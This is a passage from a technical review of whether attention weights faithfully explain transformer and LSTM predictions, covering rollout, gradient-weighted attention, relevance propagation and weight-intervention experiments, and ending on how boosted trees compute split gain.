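In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured mixing in BERT by computing how sensitive each position's vector was to each input token, expressed as a share of the total. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share in 30% of cases. Yet after a learned linear transformation, the input token nearest to the vector was the right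 one 93% of the time, even in the last layer. A late vector at the position of "waste" can therefore be easy to identify as "waste" even though most of its content comes from the rest of the review.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose an attention head's value vectors have a single entry, and the three tokens in a text have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Every later layer receives the same number, so the prediction is the same, even though the first set of weights highlights the middle token and the second highlights the two at the ends.

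Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist whenever a text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so any text of 66 or more tokens has infinitely many alternatives. They proposed removing the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token no longer has the largest weight, and the first, whose value is 0, gets no weight. In BERT, the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers disappeared when they used effective attention. Effective and raw attention also grew less alike as texts got longer.

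Two later papers qualify the result. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof holds the value vectors fixed and counts any weights that would produce the same output, even though a head computes its weights from queries and keys and so cannot produce every set of weights. It also finds that the size of the key vectors affects whether the weights are unique. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective weights are no longer a probability distribution (those in the example add up to 0.6) and suggests a different correction that preserves the distribution.

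The original map is still accurate, since the head did compute 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. But the proof shows that two maps can differ without changing the prediction. Finding out whether such alternatives are easy to find in trained models requires experiments that alter the weights.

### Residual connections, heads and layers

Attention maps do not show what a transformer layer does after the heads have produced their outputs. The layer first adds each position's original vector back in (the residual connection). It then rescales the result (layer normalisation) and passes it through a feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

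Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, worked out how much of a position's new vector in BERT comes from the other tokens. The answer shrinks as the calculation takes in more of the layer:

| Included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97% |
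| Weights and vector lengths | 85% |
| Also the residual connection | 22% |
| Also layer normalisation | 19% |

The attention map describes the smaller part of what happens at each layer. This analysis leaves out the feed-forward network, which is a further step.

The 19% seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a token's own share is down to 30.6% after a single layer because the two calculations count context differently. Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the other tokens' effects, so effects that point in opposite directions both count. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors before measuring their combined size, so opposing effects cancel.

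BERT produces 144 attention maps for every text, one per head per layer, so anyone who uses attention as an explanation also has to choose which maps to show. Showing only the last layer ignores the information that earlier layers moved between tokens, and averaging the heads counts a head the model hardly uses as much as one it depends on.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to combine the layers. For each layer it averages the heads into one matrix W, in which each row holds the weights for one position, and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

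A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. Here is the calculation for the two-word text "not good" in a model with two layers that makes its prediction from the final vector at "good":

| Layer and position | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" | "not" after mixing in I | "good" after mixing in I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
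| Layer 2, "good" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Information from "not" can reach the final vector by two routes. It can stay at "not" in layer 1 and move to "good" in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Or it can move to "good" in layer 1 and stay there, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The total is 0.45, although the last layer's attention weight on "not" is only 0.2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effects on the prediction with the attention scores. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a larger pre-trained model that classifies film reviews. There they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

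Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which the 19% figure suggests greatly overstates attention's share. With a split of one-fifth to four-fifths, the rollout score of "not" in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.19. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. In models that write text one token at a time, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so rollout scores are biased toward the start of the text unless the user corrects for it, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The first token is also usually a sink in these models.

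Some recent papers still defend or use rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout shows more directly than gradient-based methods how a transformer routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to describe how attention spreads, and does not claim that it tracks what happens to the vectors.

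### Attention times gradient

Rollout also gives the same map for every possible output, a limitation that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) emphasise in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient fixes this. The score for position j is

αⱼ × ∂s/∂αⱼ

where s is the model's score for the chosen output. In the two-token example the gradients are 0.1 and 4, so the products are 0.09 and 0.40, which are exactly the contributions. If the second token lowered the logit by 4 per unit of weight, its product would be −0.40, with the correct sign. The match is exact because the logit there is a weighted sum. In a deep network, the gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change in the weight, and the position may still hold a mixture of many words.

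Chrysostomou and Aletras compared raw attention with attention times gradient on five kinds of text classifier and five datasets. They removed the word each score ranked highest and counted how often the predicted class changed. With one common form of attention, the class changed in 8.4% of cases for raw attention and 11.7% for attention times gradient. With another form, the figures were 5.4% and 8.2%. To counteract the mixing, they then added a learned score for each word that doesn't depend on its context. This raised the figures for attention times gradient to as much as 14.0%, but made raw attention slightly worse.

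### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to trace the prediction backward from the logit through the entire network. At each layer, it divides the amount each unit has received among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the amounts in every layer add up to the logit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. None of the other corrections divides the logit layer by layer in this way. In the two-token example, LRP would first split 0.49 into 0.09 and 0.40, then continue into the encoder and split the 0.40 into 0.30 for the first word and 0.10 for the second.

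Attention multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. Chefer and colleagues show that the standard rule for dividing relevance then no longer preserves the total. Early versions of the method for transformers also skipped the feed-forward networks. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance to restore the total, multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, discard negative results, and combine the layers by matrix multiplication, as in rollout.

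They tested the method on an image transformer with a deletion curve that tracks accuracy, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1, the last layer's raw attention 24.0 and a plain version of LRP 41.9. The plain version came last even though it follows the whole network, so the choice of rules matters a great deal. A variant of their method that used only the last layer scored 18.0, which suggests that most of the gain came from the gradients and relevance rather than from combining the layers. Because the method discards negative results, its maps can't show evidence against the prediction.

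### Getting the sign right

Raw attention, norm-weighted attention and rollout are never negative. Readers usually take a highlighted word as a reason for the prediction, but it may be a reason against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for this problem. The test removes the feature with the largest absolute explanation score and records the change in the predicted class's probability. The explanation fails on that input if the score is positive but the probability rises, or if the score is negative but the probability falls. In the two-token example, the first token has the largest raw attention score, but deleting it raises the logit from 0.49 to 4, which is a violation. Under attention times gradient, the second token has the largest absolute score, and deleting it lowers the logit to 0.1, as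 its positive score implies.

Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature, which guards somewhat against the dependence on procedure described above. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation for two text datasets and one of questions about images:

| Explanation score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
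| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The scores in the third row are also never negative, yet they fail much less often than raw attention. Raw attention must therefore fail partly because it picks the wrong feature, and not only because it has no sign. Norm-weighted attention did about as badly as raw attention. Almost all the methods failed more often as the researchers added layers to the models.

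Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the problem. Explanations that failed the sign test scored almost the same on both metrics as those that passed, probably because the metrics average over many features and one wrong sign at the top barely changes the score. The sign test, by contrast, checks only the top feature, so an explanation can pass even if all the features below it are in the wrong order.

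### How the scores compare in recent removal tests

The corrected scores also outperform rollout on image transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet photographs, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, a gradient-weighted attention method 0.37, and the paper's own method, which keeps negative scores as well as positive ones, 0.38. Rollout was further behind on two other datasets, scoring 0.15 and 0.18 while the other three methods scored about 0.4 or above.

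The results for recommendation systems are more erratic. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) studied models that use a person's history to predict whether they will keep watching a short video or which film they will choose next. They trained two copies of each model. They took attributions from the first and trained the second with random 5% portions of each history missing, so that masked histories would resemble its training data. They then sorted the items in each history by attribution, divided them into groups of 5%, masked one group at a time, and correlated the groups' average attributions with the second copy's predicted probabilities. A perfect score is −1, because masking the most important items should produce the lowest probability.

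| Model | Method | Videos, 100 items | Videos, 1,000 items | Films, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Plain transformer | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
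| BERT4Rec | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| Convolutional network | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |

SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers designed for recommendation, and attention tracing is a form of rollout that starts from the last item in the history. Its score of +0.930 means that masking the items with the most attention did the least damage, so a user would have done better to reverse the ranking. On films, the same kind of transformer gave −0.951. A developer who had validated attention tracing on one dataset would not have known that it behaved differently on the other.

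Gradient-weighted attention did better in all nine comparisons. It did poorly only on the plain transformer with long histories, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to softmax weights becoming nearly uniform as sequences grow. That can't be the full explanation, because the method scored better than −0.9 on the other two transformers at the same length, and on the plain one it did worse at 500 items (−0.368) than at 750 (−0.666). Pandey and colleagues also conclude that gradient methods such as integrated gradients are the most faithful overall. But they ran those only on the convolutional network, which has no attention, so the table doesn't show how they would do on a transformer. The two-copy design also has a weakness, because the second copy may not rely on the same items as the first, whose attributions are being tested.

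Results from biology are a reason not to generalise from the success of integrated gradients. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, tested transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They removed genes from the bottom and from the top of each ranking and took the difference between the areas, so higher is better:

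| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |
| LRP, better of two rules | 1.283 | 1.085 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

Rollout was no better than random on two of the three models. Integrated gradients came close to LRP on the first model but did far worse than random on the third, where rollout also beat it. LRP was the only method that worked on all three. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this same test to choose LRP's rules for each model, which slightly favours LRP. But the weaker of the two rules in their comparison also beat every other method on every model.

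## What happens when attention weights are changed

Researchers can test an attention map by overwriting the weights and running the rest of the model unchanged. In the first such experiments, in 2019, very different weights often gave almost the same prediction in small text classifiers. Researchers have since disagreed about what this implies, partly because the result depends on the type of model, the task and the training.

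### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give different predictions. They tested both ideas on models with a single attention layer, mainly using a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as the encoder. For comparison, they also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours.

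They trained these models on ten datasets. Seven are for two-way classification. Two of these cover sentiment, in single sentences from film reviews (SST) and in whole reviews (IMDb). The other five tasks are to detect whether a tweet mentions a drug's side effects, tell hockey from baseball in newsgroup posts, tell business from world news, recognise diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, and tell chronic from acute anaemia in such summaries. The remaining three datasets involve two texts: questions about CNN articles, questions about short lists of facts (bAbI), and inference between two sentences (SNLI).

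For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and 0.4 means 70% of the pairs agree. The table gives the average τ for each dataset, with a range where it differed between classes or subtasks.

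| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
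| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the LSTM, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed more with each other, with correlations higher by 0.2 or more on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that part of the disagreement could be noise, because a long document has many irrelevant words whose ranking means little. But the same noise should also have lowered the correlations for the simple encoder, they pointed out, and those were much higher. They could not rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words.

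### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

To test the second idea, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions, 100 times for each text. In every dataset they found texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly changed the output. For the film review in which "waste" had a large weight, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

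They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction nearly the same. They allowed the output to change by at most 0.01 in classification and inference and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For example, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives a JSD of 0.37.

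For many texts the search came close to the maximum. In the "waste" review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the score was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so presenting either map as the reason is misleading.

Discharge summaries that the model classified as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the output a lot, and the search for adversarial weights found only ones similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction changes greatly when attention shifts away from them. They also conceded that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

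### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, which ignored what the encoder does to the words and checked only whether the attention weights reflect how much each vector matters to the layers above. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so the weights still summed to 1. Without this rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would shrink toward zero, which never happens in training.

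The experiments used classifiers trained to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. The main model combined words into sentences and then sentences into a document, with attention at both stages. Only the second-stage weights, one for each sentence, were altered.

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the class probabilities more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But the two removals often had almost the same effect even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the predicted class and removing the random sentence did not. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3%. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither removal changed the class, although the documents typically had ten sentences or fewer.

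Serrano and Smith attributed this partly to redundancy, since several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. They therefore also removed vectors one at a time, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed, and judged a ranking better if it needed fewer removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random order and with two other rankings, one by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight and one by the product of weight and gradient.

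Removing items in order of attention usually changed the predicted class with fewer removals than a random order, but with more than ranking by the gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In 10 of these 16 models, it needed fewer on more than half the texts. Ranking by the product of attention and the gradient was often slightly better still. In recurrent models with one attention layer over all the words, texts hundreds of words long often had to lose a large share of their words before the class changed. A reader looking only at the few words with the highest attention weights would have missed much of what the prediction depended on.

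### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) were convinced by the weak correlations but rejected, for two reasons, the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the adversarial weights.

A layer trained together with the rest of the model produces the attention weights. Jain and Wallace overwrote these weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Attention may also provide one of several possible explanations. An average IMDb review in their data has 179 tokens, which a two-way classifier reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings lead to the same result.

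Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on LSTM classifiers, using six of the seven two-way datasets.

**Uniform weights.** One experiment compared the F1 score of the ordinary model with that of a model trained with the same weight on every word. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform attention |
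|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Attention barely improved performance on SST and the news and newsgroup datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions, so they dropped the news and newsgroup datasets but kept SST as a borderline case.

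In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary when nobody is deliberately changing them. The weights varied little on SST but a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so the very different adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less surprising.

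One test imposed the frozen attention weights from a trained LSTM on a small network that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

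The LSTM's weights gave the best F1 of the three on all four datasets, though on SST the differences were tiny. The weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because the LSTM could give high weights to useful words and still base its prediction on information stored at other positions.

**Adversarial training of the whole model.** In place of altering the weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to reproduce the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text it minimised

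(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. The table shows a moderate adversary for each dataset, and the F1 of one whose weights were about as different from the originals as the method could make them.

| Dataset | Original F1 | Moderate adversary: F1 (JSD) | Extreme adversary: F1 (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
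| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.643 (0.69) |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.872 (0.69) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.811 (0.65) |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.885 (0.69) |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the text-by-text search had made attention seem much easier to manipulate than it is. For the same change in predictions, the search changed attention much more than a trained model could. But their results also confirm that adversarial models exist. On IMDb, a model with attention on almost entirely different words lost less than two points of F1, while on diabetes the loss was 13 points.

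Wiegreffe and Pinter also imposed adversarial weights on the simpler word-by-word network, where F1 fell to 0.503 on diabetes, 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDb. Anaemia was an exception at 0.932, partly because the adversary's weights there stayed closer to the originals. They took the poor results as evidence that adversarial attention misses something that ordinary attention learns.

The same result can also support Jain and Wallace. The adversarial LSTM that supplied the IMDb weights scored 0.905 on the task itself, so it was accurate even though its attention map pointed to words that were poor guides to the answer. Someone who saw only its predictions and its map could not have known that the words were poor guides.

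### Which of the original claims survive

Both sides accept that the finding for recurrent encoders still holds: attention weights correlate only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, though neither of these measures is a perfect standard.

The claim that very different attention weights can give the same prediction also holds up, but not for every task. The evidence is strongest for film reviews, where the claim holds even for a whole trained model, and weakest for the diabetes task.

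Jain and Wallace infer from these alternatives that attention is unfaithful, but that inference is less secure. Two models can reach the same predictions by using different words, and each can have an accurate attention map, so the second model's map doesn't show that the first's is wrong. Overwriting the weights within one model supports a narrower conclusion. If the score stays at 0.01 when the weight moves from "waste" to "was", attention on "waste" was not necessary for that score, though it might still have been sufficient. The two sides were partly arguing about necessity and sufficiency, which the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics measure separately.

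The title claim of *Attention is not Explanation* is too broad, since attention agreed fairly well with gradients when the encoder was simple. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate over whether attention explains predictions.

### Why the encoder and the task matter

A recurrent encoder mixes information between words, so removing the vector at one word can leave copies of its evidence in other vectors. Moving attention to another word may pick up one of those copies. Serrano and Smith tested this by changing the encoder. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. With no encoder, it changed after even fewer, and ranking by attention was about as good as ranking by gradient, or better.

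How the evidence is spread through the text also matters. A long film review may express the same opinion in a dozen places, while a discharge summary may mention diabetes only once or twice. In the second case, attention can't be moved to other passages with the same evidence, because there are none.

Tasks also differ in how much they depend on learned attention weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) compared models with learned and uniform weights. Uniform weights reduced performance by an average of 0.1% on tasks with a single text, 49.5% on tasks with a pair of texts, and 51.2% on tasks such as translation where the model generates text. This is probably because a model can classify a review from one overall summary, but a translation model needs a different part of the source sentence for each word it produces, and uniform weights give it the same average every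 time.

According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the 2019 study concluded that attention agrees with importance measures and human judgement on tasks with two texts, but isn't a faithful explanation on tasks with only one. The finding for two texts fits poorly with Jain and Wallace's correlations. With the LSTM, these were 0.11 to 0.44 on their three two-text tasks, no better than on most of the single-text tasks. A model may depend on its attention weights for good performance even though they rank individual words badly.

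### Training that makes predictions depend on attention

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, asked whether better training could make attention more reliable. They first considered why ordinary LSTM classifiers are so insensitive to their attention weights. When the last layer is linear, the logit is a weighted average of the logits each position would give if it had all the attention.

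Suppose three positions have logits of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Their weighted average lies between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the attention weights are, so the predicted probability stays between 87% and 89%. If the logits are instead 0, 2.5 and 0, the probability is 88% when the middle position has a weight of 0.8, but only 56% when its weight is 0.1.

Ordinary LSTMs were closer to the first case. On business and world news, a single position alone would give the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. Even the vectors for neutral words contained the prediction for the whole text. Tutek and Šnajder attributed this to the training objective, which rewards predicting the right class but not keeping each vector close to its own word.

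They tried several remedies. One, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between a position's vector and the original vector of its word. Another also trains the model to guess words hidden from it. They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models. The table gives the results for one common form of attention, with F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Fall after shuffling | F1 with tying | Fall after shuffling |
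|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| Business or world news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying hardly affected F1 when the model used its learned attention weights, but it made the predictions depend much more on those weights. On business and world news, it lowered the average probability predicted from a single position to 0.615, not far from the neutral 0.5. Guessing hidden words had a similar but uneven effect.

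In preliminary tests on IMDb, shuffling attention weights hurt ordinary models less as they got deeper. The drop was 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tying also helped with deeper models, but usually less.

A model that depends on its attention weights meets one condition for a faithful attention map, but the map can still mislead if the vectors being weighted mix information from several words. Tutek and Šnajder also defined a faithful map as one that puts most of its weight on words a person would judge relevant. That definition is closer to plausibility, and they did not check directly whether the highlighted words were the ones their models used.

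In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained an LSTM to predict how one person or thing in a sentence feels about, or affects, another. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". The researchers penalized the model during training when its attention departed from those words.

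One study used leave-one-out to identify the word that most influenced each prediction, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, to find it. The datasets were GFBF, which records whether one thing is good or bad for another, and MPQA, which records opinions in news articles.

For correct predictions on GFBF, training on the human labels cut the average number of words from 8.46 to 2.02, and 100 labelled examples were enough to cut it to 2.06. Before this training, 78% of the attention was on words ranked above the most influential one, which is worse than the 50% average for a random ranking.

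On MPQA, people found attention trained on human labels sensible in 93.3% of cases, compared with 87.9% for ordinary attention. The training made attention more plausible but did not make it faithful. A reader checking words in order of attention would still have to check 16.98 on average to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it received 68.8% of the attention. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the marked phrases were the problem, because they averaged more than four words on MPQA, compared with fewer than two on GFBF, and included words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

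Accuracy rose on both datasets, from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA when the model only had to classify known relations. A developer could easily have concluded from the higher accuracy and more sensible maps on MPQA that the explanations had also improved.

Developers can also train a model so that its attention hides a feature it uses, as Tutek and Šnajder note.

### Interventions in 2026

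These experiments helped move research from looking at attention maps to intervening on attention heads, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Removing a weight and rescaling the others is still a common method. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies it to the reasoning that language models write before an answer. It removes attention to one step in every head of a layer block, then recalculates the output. The result is approximate because later steps already contain information from the removed step. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which modifies attention by design, pairs every measurement of attention with a test of the output because a change in attention doesn't guarantee a change in the output.

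Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in language models that predict one token at a time. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain information from earlier in the text. They increased attention to these tokens by adding a constant to their relevance scores before the softmax in every head and layer. With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in a small Llama model. Because the original weights were small, the share of all attention that moved was much smaller than these percentages.

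The extra attention brought little benefit. GPT-2 and the Llama model with about 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it only twice. OPT-1.3B, an older open model, improved by up to 2.8 points over short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 over longer ones, so the net effect was near zero.

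By contrast, inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. In GPT-2, when the boundaries were up to 80 tokens back, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while several of the null results are for tokens 40 or more positions back. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", which the methods section defines only for attention weights, so it is unclear how far the figures measure the models' predictions. They also added the same constant in every head, and a more selective change might have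 worked.

Dangal and Shakya also claim that the rate at which attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Their figures for three models suggest that it does, since the models whose attention faded more were less accurate. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had faded by 82% in OPT, which picked out the right name in 84% of trials. The corresponding figures were 90% and 58.5% for the smaller Llama, and 92% and 10% for GPT-2. However, GPT-2 is also about a tenth the size of the other two, which may partly explain its low accuracy.

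A medical forecasting model gave a much more favourable result for attention. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) predicted hospital patients' next measurements from the latest value and recent trend of each variable, such as heart rate or creatinine. They set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaled the others and compared the errors on the same predictions. On a dataset with 37 variables, the mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from a baseline of about 0.0023. When they did the same with the three least attended variables, the error changed by about 0.00001.

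The model's design helps explain the difference. Each attention weight applies to one variable's data, and no encoder mixes in the other variables beforehand. In this respect the model resembles the text models without an encoder in Serrano and Smith's tests. Different measurements may also be less interchangeable than the sentences of a review.

The test is still easy to pass, because masking variables with weights near zero can hardly change the result, regardless of their importance to the model. A fairer comparison would mask three random variables, or rank the variables by gradient as Serrano and Smith did. The effect also varied widely. Masking the top three variables raised the error more than a hundredfold for blood oxygen saturation but only 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

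The attention map covers only part of the prediction. The model starts with the latest value of the variable it is forecasting and adds corrections from the attention layers. In one case, a patient's latest creatinine value was 8.89 mg/dL and the model predicted 9.34. Attention determined only the correction of 0.45.

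## How gain importance is computed in tree ensembles, and where it misleads

The training software computes gain importance while it chooses the splits of each tree, so gain also reflects accidents of training, such as the order of the splits and the noise in the data. Unlike attention weights, gain plays no part in calculating the finished model's predictions.

### How a boosted tree chooses a split

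Boosting builds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. For every training case, the software uses the current prediction to compute g, the slope of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and h, the rate at which that slope changes. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual logarithmic loss, g = p − y and h = p(1 − p), where p is the current predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

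A split divides the cases at one point of the tree into a left and a right group. Chen and Guestrin give its gain in XGBoost as

gain = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

G_L and H_L are the sums of g and h over the left group, G_R and H_R are the sums over the right group, and G and H are the sums over both. The developer sets λ, which pulls the leaves' scores toward zero, and γ, a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. Both limit overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. If a group becomes a leaf, its score is −G / (H + λ), with G and H summed over only that group.

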